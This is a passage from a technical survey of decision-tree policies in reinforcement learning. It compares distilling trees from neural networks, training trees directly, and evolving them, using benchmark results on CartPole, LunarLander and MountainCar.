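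Teachers with the same return can yield trees that perform differently. When Marton and colleagues replaced PPO with A2C, a simpler policy gradient algorithm, the CartPole network again scored a perfect 500, but depth-8 trees distilled from it averaged 223, compared with 476 for those distilled from the PPO network. A2C may produce policies that are harder for a tree to copy, though Marton and colleagues did not test this. They distilled the best-performing network, which may not be the one that yields the best tree.

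### Newer results and continuous actions

DiPRL (Hu et al., 2026) trains a chain of if-else conditions, which is a tree that grows on only one side. It starts with a soft mixture of chains of different lengths and penalizes spreading weight across them. By the end of training, almost all the weight is on one chain, so extracting that chain discards very little. On DoorKey, extraction lowered π-PRL's score from 0.63 to 0.32, while DiPRL's stayed at 0.95.

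Hu and colleagues compared DiPRL with VIPER on nine tasks, with three seeds and a depth limit of 6. VIPER did better on Acrobot and MountainCar, and both methods scored 500 on CartPole. DiPRL did better on DoorKey, LunarLander and all four tasks with continuous actions, which are simulated robot tasks. On one of these, the hurdle race, DiPRL scored 724 and VIPER scored −1,107.

Each condition in a DiPRL tree tests a weighted sum of all the features, whereas each test in a VIPER tree uses one feature. A single DiPRL condition balances the CartPole pole for all 500 steps, but it contains four weights and a constant, so it is harder to tell from it than from a VIPER test which way the pole must lean before the cart moves left. The two methods' trees are therefore not equally readable, even though they have the same depth limit.

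Direct training was not reliably better in these experiments either. Hu and colleagues also ran DTSemNets with its default settings. This method, which trains trees with weighted tests directly, scored 327 on CartPole and 0 on DoorKey, well below VIPER on both.

Continuous actions are a problem for small trees because each leaf normally gives one fixed output. In Pendulum, for example, a tree with 28 leaves can apply at most 28 different forces. Distillation may make this worse, because a regression tree predicts the average of the teacher's actions in each leaf. If the teacher pushes hard to the left in some of a leaf's states and hard to the right in others, the average may be almost no push.

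Some direct methods put a short formula at each leaf instead. ICCT (Interpretable Continuous Control Trees, 2022) uses hard tests when acting and soft ones for gradients, much like SYMPOL, but its leaves contain weighted sums of a few features. *SPLIT-PO* (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025) extended ICCT so that training can switch off unnecessary tests. On LunarLander with continuous actions, SPLIT-PO's returns ranged from 130 to 285, compared with 287 for a neural network. The *SPLIT-PO* poster gives a return of 279 for ICCT with 214 parameters, compared with the network's 69,124 parameters. Such trees can nearly match a network, but part of the policy is in the formulas. The results do not include a distilled tree with similar leaves, so they cannot show whether direct training was necessary.

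### Where direct training won

The table combines the three comparisons. SYMPOL's opponent is the best distilled tree on each task, including VIPER's.

| Comparison | Direct training clearly better | No clear difference | Distillation clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTPO and VIPER | Navigation3D, tiger and antelope, system administrator (tree network), tic-tac-toe | 11 tasks | Pendulum, FrozenLake 12 by 12 |
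| SYMPOL and distilled trees | CartPole, LunarLander, Pendulum, empty room, LavaGap 7 | Acrobot, MountainCar, DoorKey, LavaGap 5 | DistShift |
| DiPRL and VIPER | DoorKey, LunarLander, four continuous robot tasks | CartPole | Acrobot, MountainCar |

SYMPOL's loss on DistShift, a grid world with lava, was small, at 0.939 against 0.954.

Direct training has 15 clear wins and distillation has five. In eight of the 15, including all four robot tasks, the teacher network did clearly worse than the directly trained policy, so even a perfect copy would have lost. In the hurdle race, for example, the PPO teacher scored −780, although DiPRL used the same training settings. These eight wins come from bad teachers rather than an imitation gap, but they are still useful evidence because a user who can't train a good network has no good teacher to distill.

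In the other seven, the teacher did at least about as well as the direct policy, so the distilled tree lost return in copying the teacher. Three of these results look fragile. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, VIPER scored 500 on CartPole and 164 on LunarLander, which would have tied with SYMPOL on CartPole and beaten it on LunarLander. In Marton and colleagues' experiments, VIPER scored 0.963 on DoorKey, slightly above DiPRL's 0.95, although the versions of the task may differ. The Pendulum result is also doubtful, since VIPER scored −207 with 16 leaves on the version with two actions. That leaves tic-tac-toe, the empty room and DiPRL's win on LunarLander, where DiPRL also had more powerful tests.

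### What makes a comparison fair

Tree size is the easiest condition to match. Vos and Verwer matched it by limiting both methods to 16 leaves. SYMPOL's trees have about 25 tests on average, close to the 30 of the depth-5 distilled trees and far below the 145 of the depth-8 ones. But SYMPOL could concentrate its tests on a few paths of depth 7, while the smaller distilled trees were limited to depth 5. Limiting the number of leaves instead of the depth would have let the distilled trees grow deeper paths too.

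A count of training steps should include the teacher's, as it did in these experiments. DTPO used about 15 million steps, while VIPER used 10 million for its DQN teacher and about 4.7 million for the trees. On CartPole, DTPO took 0.6 hours and VIPER took 7.1, of which about 6.7 went to training the teacher. Someone who already has a good network could therefore distil it in less time than DTPO needs to train a tree. Vos and Verwer had not optimised their DQN code, so these figures may exaggerate the teacher's share of the time.

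The methods were not tuned equally. Marton and colleagues gave SYMPOL, the soft tree and the teacher network 60 tuning trials each, but they tuned the network for its own return rather than for that of the tree distilled from it. Vos and Verwer tried different learning rates and batch sizes while developing DTPO. Their DQN teacher averaged only 306 on CartPole, a task that a single test on a weighted sum of the inputs can solve perfectly, so the teacher's settings were probably poor.

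A fair test would therefore train several teachers, distil each one, and keep the tree with the highest return, within the same total budget as the direct method. It would also need more than three to five training runs. On FrozenLake 8 by 8, for example, DTPO scored 0.42 with a standard error of 0.23, while VIPER scored 0.85, and even that large a gap is less than two standard errors.

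## Correcting distilled trees for return and size

Distillation can take return into account. Researchers have used return to change how the tree is fitted, which leaves it keeps, the numbers in its tests, and how the teacher is trained.

### Fitting the tree to advantages

The method that Li and colleagues call Dpic changes what the tree is fitted to. It starts from the identity that Bastani and colleagues also use, written here with the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ of the teacher $\pi^*$:

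$$J(T) = J(\pi^*) + \sum_s \rho_T(s)\, A(s, T(s))$$

Here $T$ is the tree and $\rho_T(s)$ is its discounted number of visits to state $s$. Maximising the sum would maximise return, but $\rho_T$ changes with every candidate tree. Dpic replaces it with the teacher's visits, taken from a fixed record $D$ of the teacher's episodes. TRPO, a policy gradient algorithm, makes the same substitution to estimate whether a new policy improves on the old one, hence the name "policy improvement criterion".

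The substitution is accurate only if the tree visits much the same states as the teacher, which a small tree may not do. A second version, Dpic-R, therefore adds a penalty $\alpha$ for every disagreement:

$$\min_T \sum_{s \in D} \Big( -A(s, T(s)) + \alpha\, \mathbb{1}[T(s) \neq \pi^*(s)] \Big)$$

The row of 19 states, with a prize of 30 near the left end and 29.5 at the right end, shows what both parts do. If reaching either end finishes the episode, "always left" loses 30 in the state where the teacher turns off to collect its prize. "Always right" loses nothing in any of the nine states on the teacher's path, because the teacher could still turn round and collect the prize. Comparing advantages therefore selects "always right", the better tree, while DAgger and VIPER choose "always left".

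This success is partly luck. If the right end held no prize, "always right" would earn nothing, but its cost on the teacher's path would still be zero. A one-test tree that copies the teacher perfectly and earns 30 would also have zero cost. The penalty would break the tie in favour of the one-test tree.

Few teachers supply both $Q$ and $V$. Li and colleagues fill in the missing one by assuming that the teacher chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$ and that $V$ is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{Q(s,a)}$ over all actions. The advantage of an action is then the logarithm of its probability. For a PPO teacher, this measures the network's confidence in the action, which may differ from how much return a mistake would lose.

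They compared the methods on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, using only the teacher's data and six size limits between 1 and 63 nodes. They report that Dpic had the highest return in 15 of the 18 settings, but this compares the best of four Dpic variants with the best of three baselines. Dpic-R alone beat behavioral cloning in 11 settings, tied in one and lost in six, and it beat VIPER without student data in 16. They chose its penalty $\alpha$ from five values by return, an advantage the baselines did not have.

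Without the penalty, Dpic scored lower than behavioral cloning more often than it scored higher. On CartPole with a limit of three nodes, it scored 17.8, compared with 175.7 for cloning and 171.7 for VIPER. CartPole has only two actions, so VIPER's weights already equal the return lost by choosing the wrong one. The gap between Dpic and VIPER must therefore come from how the two methods sample states and choose splits.

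The objective can matter more when there are more actions. On Pong, VIPER scored −7.6 when trained only on the teacher's data. Adding the advantage objective, still using only the teacher's data, raised the score to about 21, which is the maximum and matches ordinary VIPER. The resulting tree also visited states more like the teacher's than ordinary VIPER's tree did.

Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, also use the teacher's action values (Q-values), but to group states before building the tree. They group two states if their lists of Q-values point in nearly the same direction. For example, states with Q-values of (10, 9) and (9, 10) have different best actions, but the lists are almost parallel. If the states share a leaf, one of them gets an action worth 9 instead of 10. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the lost return, and this bound shrinks as the groups become more uniform.

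On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, RGMDT's 64-node tree scored 777 with 80,000 training samples, while CART scored 449. With 800,000 samples, RGMDT scored 459 and CART 461, so the advantage disappeared with more data. RGMDT's tests also use weighted sums of features. In a multi-agent task, replacing them with CART's tests lowered the reward from 42 to 26, nearly as much as removing the grouping, which lowered it to 24.

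### Pruning after distillation

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the distillation method in the 2026 pruning study, already merges redundant branches at the end. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* goes further and removes nodes that do affect the policy, as long as the return stays high enough. Its main method, DACP, works as follows:

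1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, at first about the square root of the tree's size.
3. Run the new tree and measure its return. Keep the change if the return has not fallen too far since the last accepted tree and is above a fixed floor.
4. If it fails, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves with the same action, and return to step 1 until no removal passes.

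The corridor with a gap makes a small example. The best policy walks in cell 1, jumps in cell 2 and walks in cell 3, for a return of 7.20. Suppose the tree first separates cell 1 from the others and then cell 2 from cell 3. When pruning removes a leaf, its neighbour's action takes over. Let each removal lose at most 15% of the original return, with a floor at 80%:

| Leaf removed | Action that changes | Return before | Return after | Lowest allowed | Decision |
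|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell 2 | walk in cell 2 | 7.20 | 0 | 6.12 | reject |
| cell 3 | jump in cell 3 | 7.20 | 6.39 | 6.12 | accept |
| cell 1 | jump in cell 1 | 6.39 | 5.39 | 5.76 | reject |
| cells 2 and 3 | walk in both | 6.39 | 0 | 5.76 | reject |

The agent visits each cell once, so only the measured return, not the visit counts, can distinguish the harmless first merger from the fatal one. Pruning here ends with the best one-test tree, but this depends on the tests in the original tree. If that tree had first separated cell 3 from the others, removing the leaf for cell 1 would also have passed, with a return of 6.20, and pruning would have stopped at a slightly worse tree.

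On LunarLander with continuous engine power, DACP reduced a tree's leaves by 97%, from 1,024 to 32, and the average return fell by 13%, from 236.5 to 206.4. On CartPole, the last step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance, though Vos and Verwer's directly trained tree has only four.

The LunarLander figures are noisy. The return fell to 138 at 116 leaves, rose to 206 at 32, and dropped to 168 at 31. Returns of single episodes had a standard deviation of 91 at 32 leaves and 157 at 31, so an average over 100 episodes would have a standard error of about 9 to 16 points. Picking the tree with the highest return from such a series overstates that tree's return unless it is measured again on new episodes.

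The study found that DACP did better on most tasks than cutting the tree at a fixed depth. Because CART grows trees from the top down, cutting a large tree at depth 3 gives essentially the tree that CART would have produced from the same data with a depth limit of 3. Growing a large tree and pruning it by return can therefore beat fitting a small one from the start. dtPaynt reduces large trees in a similar way but calculates each return exactly from the full model.

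### Tuning the copied tree on return

Pruning removes parts of a distilled tree but leaves the remaining tests unchanged. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (Dhebar, Deb and colleagues, 2020) also changes the numbers inside the tests. Its method fits a tree to a teacher network, keeps the top layers, and adjusts the remaining weights and thresholds with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidate settings in a population. The algorithm scores each candidate by its average return over 20 episodes, without consulting the teacher.

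On LunarLander, they started from a tree with 26 tests and tuned cut-down versions of it:

| Tests | Return before tuning | Return after tuning | Successful episodes before | Successful episodes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1,676 | −134 | 0% | 48% |
| 4 | 43 | 231 | 51% | 96% |
| 7 | 54 | 235 | 82% | 99% |
| 13 | 56 | 183 | 79% | 93% |
| 26 | 169 | 215 | 93% | 94% |

The teacher scored about 247 and succeeded in 94% of episodes. Before tuning, the tree with four tests hovered above the landing pad until time ran out. After tuning, it landed. Its structure was therefore good enough, and the problem was the numbers it got from distillation. The larger trees ended up worse than the one with seven tests, probably because the genetic algorithm had more numbers to adjust.

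These tests are much harder to read than single-feature ones. For example, the only test in one CartPole tree takes the absolute value of a constant plus two terms, one of which divides the cart's position by the square of the pole's angle. A LunarLander tree with four such tests is therefore harder to read than a CART tree of the same size.

Dhebar and colleagues also found that copying the teacher more accurately can make control worse. They fitted depth-6 LunarLander trees either to ordinary recordings or to a sample with nearly equal numbers of states for each action. The balanced sample lowered agreement with the teacher from 82% to 72% but raised successful landings from 48% to 93%. Ordinary recordings may contain few examples of an essential action.

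### Teachers that a tree can copy

Another approach keeps the student's limits and makes the teacher easier to copy. In supervised learning, *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) fits a tree to a network's predictions and adds a penalty to the network's training objective that grows with the number of tests an average example passes through. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) holds the tree's accuracy setting fixed, so that training can't lower the penalty by making the tree copy the network less accurately.

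This is slow, and *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) notes that the penalty is not differentiable and reduces accuracy somewhat. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) proposes a simpler penalty on the network's weights. On three small datasets, the tree penalty took 30 to 70 times longer than this one.

In reinforcement learning, the teacher can also learn to avoid situations that its student cannot handle. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train both together and subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward:

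$$r(s,a) - D_{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's action probabilities $\pi_S$ are from the teacher's $\pi_T$. In one maze task, the teacher can distinguish a safe path from lava but the student can't. A teacher trained without the penalty takes the shortcut through the maze, and its student fails. With the penalty, the teacher goes around the maze, and the student follows it to the goal in every test run.

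On a drone task, students succeeded in 46% of flights with the penalty, 38% without it and 8% with DAgger. On a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, the success rates were 88%, 61% and 34%. Much of the improvement over DAgger therefore came from the rest of the method, in which teacher and student share their final layer, rather than from the penalty that makes the teacher easier to copy.

The students in these experiments are neural networks with less information than their teachers, not small trees. The idea should carry over to the slippery maze, where the best depth-2 tree avoids a region it handles badly, but the experiments do not test this. A tree with one fixed action per leaf would make the penalty infinite wherever the teacher gives another action some probability, so the leaves would need action probabilities during training.

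Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, do use trees. Their method, PROPEL, keeps producing new teachers close to the current tree:

1. Start with a tree or another simple controller $\pi$.
2. Add a neural correction $f$, so that the agent's action is $\pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$, with a small $\lambda$. Hold $\pi$ fixed and train $f$ by policy gradient.
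3. Use the combined policy as the teacher, and fit a new tree to it with DAgger.
4. Return to step 2 with the new tree.

VIPER copies a finished network into a tree once, whereas PROPEL copies repeatedly and corrects the tree after each round. Verma and colleagues prove that errors from copying do not accumulate over the rounds, but they assume that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is rarely true in practice.

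On a car-racing simulator, PROPEL's trees had faster median laps than VIPER's on all three tracks that VIPER completed. They completed the other two tracks, where VIPER and its teacher crashed in most runs. However, PROPEL started from a slow, hand-written controller that already finished every track. When it started from a neural network, its trees crashed in most runs on three of the five tracks.

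### How much of the gap each correction closes

The best tree of each size is unknown in these experiments, so the table shows how much of the performance difference between a plain distilled tree and its teacher each correction recovers. If the teacher is at least as good as the best tree, the imitation gap is no larger than this difference, so each correction closes at least the listed share of the imitation gap.

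| Correction | Task | Plain tree | Corrected tree | Teacher | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dpic-R, limit of 7 nodes | CartPole | 167.8 | 194.0 | 200.0 | 81% |
| Dpic-R, limit of 31 nodes | MountainCar | −105.5 | −100.0 | −63.2 | 13% |
| Tuning on return, 4 tests | LunarLander | 43.0 | 231.4 | 247.3 | 92% |
| Tuning on return, 26 tests | LunarLander | 169.4 | 214.9 | 247.3 | 58% |
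| PROPEL | MountainCar, continuous | 64.9 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 98% |
| PROPEL | Pendulum | −394.1 | −139.1 | −132.7 | 98% |

The plain trees come from behavioral cloning in the first two rows and from VIPER in the last two. In the LunarLander rows, the plain tree is the copied 26-test tree, either cut to its top four tests or left whole. The corrections that repeatedly run a policy to improve its return recover the most return, which is plausible because they do not rely on the teacher's states. But the PROPEL result on MountainCar probably exaggerates the benefit. In Marton and colleagues' experiments, trees fitted once to a teacher's recordings scored 96 and 97 on the same task, so better distillation might have left almost nothing to correct. PROPEL's result tables also compare return but not tree size.

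Pruning needs a separate comparison because it trades return for a smaller tree. It can still raise return by removing harmful branches, as it did at some steps on Acrobot, but it cannot add a test that the copied tree lacks.

### Whether a tuned tree is still distilled

"Distilled" describes a pruned tree well, because its remaining tests and actions still come from the teacher. Return is used only to choose which parts to keep, much as DAgger keeps the tree that does best in validation. The term fits Dhebar and colleagues' final trees less well, because return determines the numbers in every test. On a task where one car follows another, their tuned tree scored 179,710, compared with 173,750 for its teacher, and had learned to keep closer to the ideal distance than the teacher did.

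*SkillTree* (2024) reverses the order. It first trains a soft tree by reinforcement learning, then distills it into a small CART tree fitted only to the soft tree's choices.

PROPEL and DTPO show how similar distillation and direct learning can be. Both repeatedly improve the current tree by policy gradient and fit a new tree to the result. DTPO counts as direct learning only because it improves the tree without a separate neural teacher.

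The label matters most when someone uses the tree to explain the network. Tuning on return does not reward agreement with the network, so a tuned tree needs a new fidelity test before it can serve as a description. If the tree replaces the network, its return and readability matter more than how its numbers were set. A comparison with direct learning should still count the episodes spent on tuning, because tuning is itself a direct search by reward.

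## Evolutionary search for tree policies

Dhebar and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to adjust the numbers in a tree distilled from a neural network. Evolutionary search can also learn a policy directly, building the whole tree using only return to evaluate candidates. It needs a simulator but no gradient.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of trees, often one or two hundred, and repeats four steps:

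1. Run every tree for some episodes, and use its average return as its score.
2. Select parents, usually favouring trees with high scores.
3. Produce offspring. Crossover swaps a random subtree of one parent with a random subtree of another. Mutation makes a random change, such as moving a threshold, testing a different feature or replacing a leaf with a new test.
4. Let good offspring take the place of worse trees, and return to step 1.

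A mutation can change any split at any time, even the root test. Changing the root usually makes the policy worse, because the tests below it suited the old root.

### Turning a string of integers into a tree

In *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees*, Custode and Iacca (2020) evolve strings of integers and translate each string into a tree. This technique, grammatical evolution, dates from 1998. It combines a grammar, a score and a search algorithm (*Rule-based Evolutionary Bayesian Learning*, 2022). The grammar lists the options for each part of a tree, and the integers determine which options are used.

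In the CartPole grammar, a tree consists of a test, a "yes" branch and a "no" branch. A test needs a feature, a comparison and a threshold, and each branch is either a leaf or another tree. To make a choice, the decoder divides the next integer by the number of options and keeps the remainder. Suppose it numbers the options from 0 and reads the string 7, 12, 259, 5, 10, 4, 128, 6, 2, 8:

| Integer | Options | Remainder | Result |
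|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 features | 3 | pole's angular velocity |
| 12 | 2 comparisons | 0 | less than |
| 259 | 168 thresholds, from −0.836 in steps of 0.01 | 91 | 0.074 |
| 5 | leaf or tree | 1 | the "yes" branch is another tree |
| 10 | 4 features | 2 | pole's angle |
| 4 | 2 comparisons | 0 | less than |
| 128 | 84 thresholds, from −0.418 in steps of 0.01 | 44 | 0.022 |
| 6 and 2 | leaf or tree | 0 and 0 | both branches of the angle test are leaves |
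| 8 | leaf or tree | 0 | the root's "no" branch is a leaf |

The string is invented, but the result has the same tests as one of the best CartPole trees that Custode and Iacca found. That tree pushes left if the angular velocity is below 0.074 and the angle is below 0.022. Otherwise, it pushes right.

A small change to the string can ruin the tree. If the 7 becomes a 6, the root tests the angle instead. The decoder then divides 259 by 84, which gives a remainder of 7 and a threshold of −0.348 radians. Episodes end when the pole tilts by 0.21 radians, so the answer to this test is always "no" and the tree always pushes the same way.

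### Leaves that learn while the tree runs

The string contains no actions. Each leaf holds a Q-value for every action and updates these values by Q-learning while the tree runs, so evolution has to find only the tests. Offspring inherit their parent's string, with any mutations, but not its Q-values, so every new tree has to learn its actions again.

On CartPole and MountainCar, each tree gets only 10 episodes, and its Q-values start at random numbers between −1 and 1. Custode and Iacca deliberately rely on this randomness, because some trees start with good actions by luck and selection keeps them. On LunarLander, the Q-values start at zero and each tree can learn for up to 1,000 episodes.

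An offspring replaces its parent only if it scores higher. At the end, the method runs the best tree for 100 episodes, deletes every node not reached in those episodes, and merges neighbouring leaves with the same action. This makes the tree smaller, but it can delete a branch for a dangerous situation that does not arise in those episodes.

To test whether learning in the leaves helps, Custode and Iacca also let evolution choose the leaves' actions. The average return of single-feature trees on CartPole fell from 497 to 471. On LunarLander, six of ten runs solved the task, compared with all ten when the leaves learned. On MountainCar, the difference was not significant.

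### Results on three tasks

Custode and Iacca ran the method ten times per setting and tested the best tree from each run on 100 new episodes. They tried ordinary trees, which test one feature at each node, and trees that test a weighted sum of all features. A run counts as a success if its best tree averages at least 475 on CartPole, −110 on MountainCar or 200 on LunarLander.

| Task | Tests | Episodes per run | Successful runs | Average return | Best return |
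|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | one feature | 200,000 | 10 | 497.3 | 500.0 |
| CartPole | weighted sum | 100,000 | 9 | 495.7 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar | one feature | 2 million | 7 | −108.2 | −101.7 |
| MountainCar | weighted sum | 4 million | 4 | −128.3 | −106.0 |
| LunarLander | weighted sum | up to 10 million | 10 | 246.1 | 272.1 |

The number of episodes equals the population size times the number of generations times the number of episodes per tree. A CartPole run could take up to 100 million steps, while DTPO used about 15 million. On LunarLander, the researchers found no settings that produced a satisfactory single-feature tree.

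The trees are small. On CartPole, trees that test single features have two to five tests, and most trees that test weighted sums have one. The best MountainCar tree has six single-feature tests. The best LunarLander tree has four tests, each of which uses a weighted sum of all eight inputs.

CartPole's 500-step limit hides a large difference between trees that test single features and trees that test weighted sums. When Custode and Iacca extended the episodes to 10,000 steps, the single-feature trees averaged between 689 and 5,846 steps. The weighted-sum trees all averaged at least 9,200 steps, and eight of the ten never failed.

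Learning at the leaves can also make a good tree worse. In two MountainCar runs with weighted sums, the best trees scored about −105 and −109 in training but −200 in testing, which is the lowest possible return. Late in training, an update had made the Q-values of two actions almost equal at one leaf, which changed the action the tree chose.

### Measuring interpretability

Custode and Iacca measure how hard a policy is to read with a formula adapted from work on mathematical expressions:

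$$M = -0.2 + 0.2\,l + 0.5\,n_o + 3.4\,n_{nao} + 4.5\,n_{naoc}$$

Here $l$ is the total number of constants, variables and operations, and $n_o$ is the number of operations. $n_{nao}$ is the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as comparisons, and $n_{naoc}$ is the number of times such operations directly follow one another. A policy with a lower $M$ should be easier to interpret.

Each single-feature test adds 17.8 to $M$, so the two-test CartPole tree has an $M$ of 35.6. One test on a weighted sum of all four features has an $M$ of 24.1. By this measure the weighted test is easier to interpret, even though explaining it takes more than a dozen equations and several approximations, while explaining the two-test tree takes a sentence. Custode and Iacca acknowledge that the measure doesn't suit trees perfectly.

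The problem is worse for the nonlinear trees of Dhebar and colleagues. Each of their tests adds up several terms, and each term multiplies powers of the features, with exponents from −3 to 3. At every node, one search looks for an equation with as few factors as possible that still separates the teacher's actions well enough, while a second search sets its weights. For MountainCar, this produced a tree with only two tests:

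1. If $|0.96 - 0.63/x^2 + 0.28/v - 0.22xv| > 0.36$, accelerate left.
2. Otherwise, if $|1.39 - 0.28x^2 - 0.30v^2| \le 0.53$, accelerate right.
3. Otherwise, do nothing.

Here $x$ and $v$ are the car's position and velocity, both rescaled to lie between 1 and 2. Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, and moving right at a speed of 0.02. The two expressions come to 0.30 and 0.04, so it accelerates right. If it moves left at the same speed, the expression in rule 1 comes to 0.43, so it accelerates left. At this position, rule 1 tests which way the car is moving, but that is very hard to see from the equation.

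This tree has four fewer tests than the best single-feature tree that Custode and Iacca evolved, and its $M$ is 66.8, compared with 106.8. They still consider it harder to interpret. It also scored lower, at −128.9 against −101.7.

### Starting from imitated trees

Evolution doesn't have to start from random trees. Costa (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Evolutionary Decision Trees*, describes a method called MENS-DT-RL, which first appeared in a 2024 journal article. It evolves single-feature trees with fixed actions at the leaves and runs each tree for 100 episodes to compute

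$$\text{score} = \text{mean return} - \text{standard deviation of return} - \alpha \times \text{number of nodes}$$

The standard deviation penalises unreliable trees, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each node, including leaves. It is 2 on LunarLander and 0.1 on the other tasks.

Costa compares three starting populations. The first contains only random trees. The second also contains a tree distilled from a neural network with DAgger and CART, and the third replaces that tree with a pruned version. Pruning tries replacing each test with one of its branches, and keeps the change unless both the score and the share of successful episodes fall. It works from the bottom of the tree upwards, whereas DACP, the method in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, starts with the least visited nodes.

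The table gives average returns after evolution, with the average number of nodes in brackets. The last task is to decide each day how much nitrogen to add to a simulated maize field. Its averages come from 30 runs, and the others come from 50:

| Task | Teacher network | Random start | Start with copied tree | Start with pruned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 | 499.9 (6) | 500.0 (7) | 500.0 (7) |
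| MountainCar | −113.0 | −113.0 (7) | −106.3 (7) | −106.7 (7) |
| LunarLander | 254.3 | −52.4 (6) | 242.1 (279) | 223.5 (50) |
| Maize | 59.2 | 2.6 (12) | 57.3 (70) | 56.7 (10) |

Evolution works without a teacher on CartPole. On MountainCar, trees evolved from a distilled copy of the teacher outperformed it. On LunarLander, however, the return comes mainly from distillation. Costa's plots show that evolving the copied tree hardly changed the return and mostly made the trees smaller. The result tables omit the copied trees before evolution, so they don't measure how much evolution adds to distillation.

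Starting the search from pruned trees still gives some of the best small trees with single-feature tests for LunarLander. The resulting trees average a score of 223, and the best one, with 18 tests, averages 238 and succeeds in 91% of episodes. SYMPOL's trees, which are about the same size, scored −57 after a million steps of training without a teacher.

The penalty on tree size may partly explain why the random start failed on LunarLander. Each new test adds two nodes and lowers the score by four points, so the search keeps it only if it immediately improves the rest of the score by more than that. A tree probably needs several tests before it can land. The penalty is so large that trees from the unpruned copy, which succeed in 92% of episodes, average −371, while trees from the random start, which almost never land successfully, average −96.

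Costa also argues that penalising the standard deviation leads to more successful trees. On MountainCar with a copied start, removing this penalty lowered the success rate from 74% to 40%. But removing the size penalty as well raised it to 81%, with trees three times as large, so the effect of penalising the standard deviation is less clear than Costa suggests.

### Continuous actions and other tasks

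The maize task has continuous actions, since the agent can add any amount of nitrogen up to 200 kg per hectare. The best evolved tree has only two tests, both on the plants' growth stage. It adds about 14 kg per hectare each day during one early stage and almost none at other times. It scores 57.7, compared with 55.2 for a fixed schedule based on an agricultural experiment. Fixed outputs are enough because a single substantial dose works well in this task.

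*BASIL* (2025) describes an extension of the method with Q-learning leaves that handles continuous actions through co-evolution, in which several populations evolve together. BASIL itself evolves short lists of symbolic rules and is designed to keep them diverse.

Other researchers have applied evolutionary search beyond the standard control tasks. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management* (Genetti et al., 2025) applies the combination of grammatical evolution and Q-learning to supply-chain decisions. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024), an overview of the field, lists a population-based method by Crespi and colleagues for multi-agent tasks. Researchers have also evolved pipelines for image input in which one model extracts features and another acts on them. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic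 Control Policies* (2025) uses a language model to help search for policies written as programs.

### Keeping many different trees

Ordinary evolutionary search tends to fill its population with similar trees. Quality-diversity search instead looks for good trees of many kinds. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible solutions into a grid and keeps the best one it finds in each cell.

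Ferigo, Custode and Iacca (2023), in *Quality–diversity optimization of decision trees for interpretable reinforcement learning*, arrange trees in a grid by depth, from 1 to 10, and by the entropy of their actions, which is 0 if a tree always takes the same action and 1 if it takes all of them equally often. A new tree competes only with the tree in its own cell, so a deep tree cannot displace a shallow one.

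On MountainCar, MAP-Elites filled 97% of the cells in all five runs, while ordinary grammatical evolution concentrated on depths 2 to 4. One of the MAP-Elites trees solves the task with a single test on a weighted sum. A user can see from the grid how much return each extra level of depth adds, whereas other methods would need a separate run for each depth. A cell may contain a poor tree even if a better one exists for that cell.

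MAP-Elites makes changes without regard to whether they would raise the return. *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this can make it slow when there are many parameters to set. On MountainCar, ordinary evolution tried about 110,000 trees to solve the task, and MAP-Elites tried about 130,000. A version that also fine-tunes the parameters in each tree needed only about 10,000 trees, which is still about a million episodes at 100 episodes per tree.

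### Best runs and average runs

Evolution depends on chance, so different runs can produce very different trees. In ten LunarLander runs by Custode and Iacca, the evolved trees earned returns between 206 and 272, with an average of 246 and a standard deviation of 19. Two neural methods in their comparison averaged 248 and 259 over ten runs. The best evolved tree beat both averages, although the mean return of the evolved trees was slightly lower than either.

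Chance alone is enough to explain the best run's lead. If returns follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs should be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, which here is $246 + 1.54 \times 19 \approx 275$. The actual best was 272.

Costa also reports averages but points out that a user needs only one tree. A single run can show that a good small tree exists. For example, Costa's best seven-node tree for MountainCar met the target of −110 in all 1,000 test episodes. But estimating how likely a user is to get such a tree requires the results of all the runs. Keeping the best tree from ten runs also means completing all ten, which on LunarLander could take 100 million episodes with Custode and Iacca's method.

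The best tree from an evolutionary search needs to be tested on new episodes, just like the best of a series of pruned trees. When Costa ran Custode and Iacca's best CartPole tree for another 1,000 episodes, its return fell only from 500 to 499.67. Scores during evolution are less reliable. All ten single-feature CartPole trees that evolved without Q-learning had perfect training scores, but their test averages were between 418 and 500.

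Evolutionary search can't prove that no better tree exists, however many runs it uses. For very small trees, a systematic search can prove this with fewer runs. The method of Demirović and colleagues needed 49,000 runs to find the best depth-2 CartPole tree on its grid for one starting state, while one evolutionary search for single-feature trees took 200,000 episodes.

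## What the tree is given as input in high-dimensional tasks

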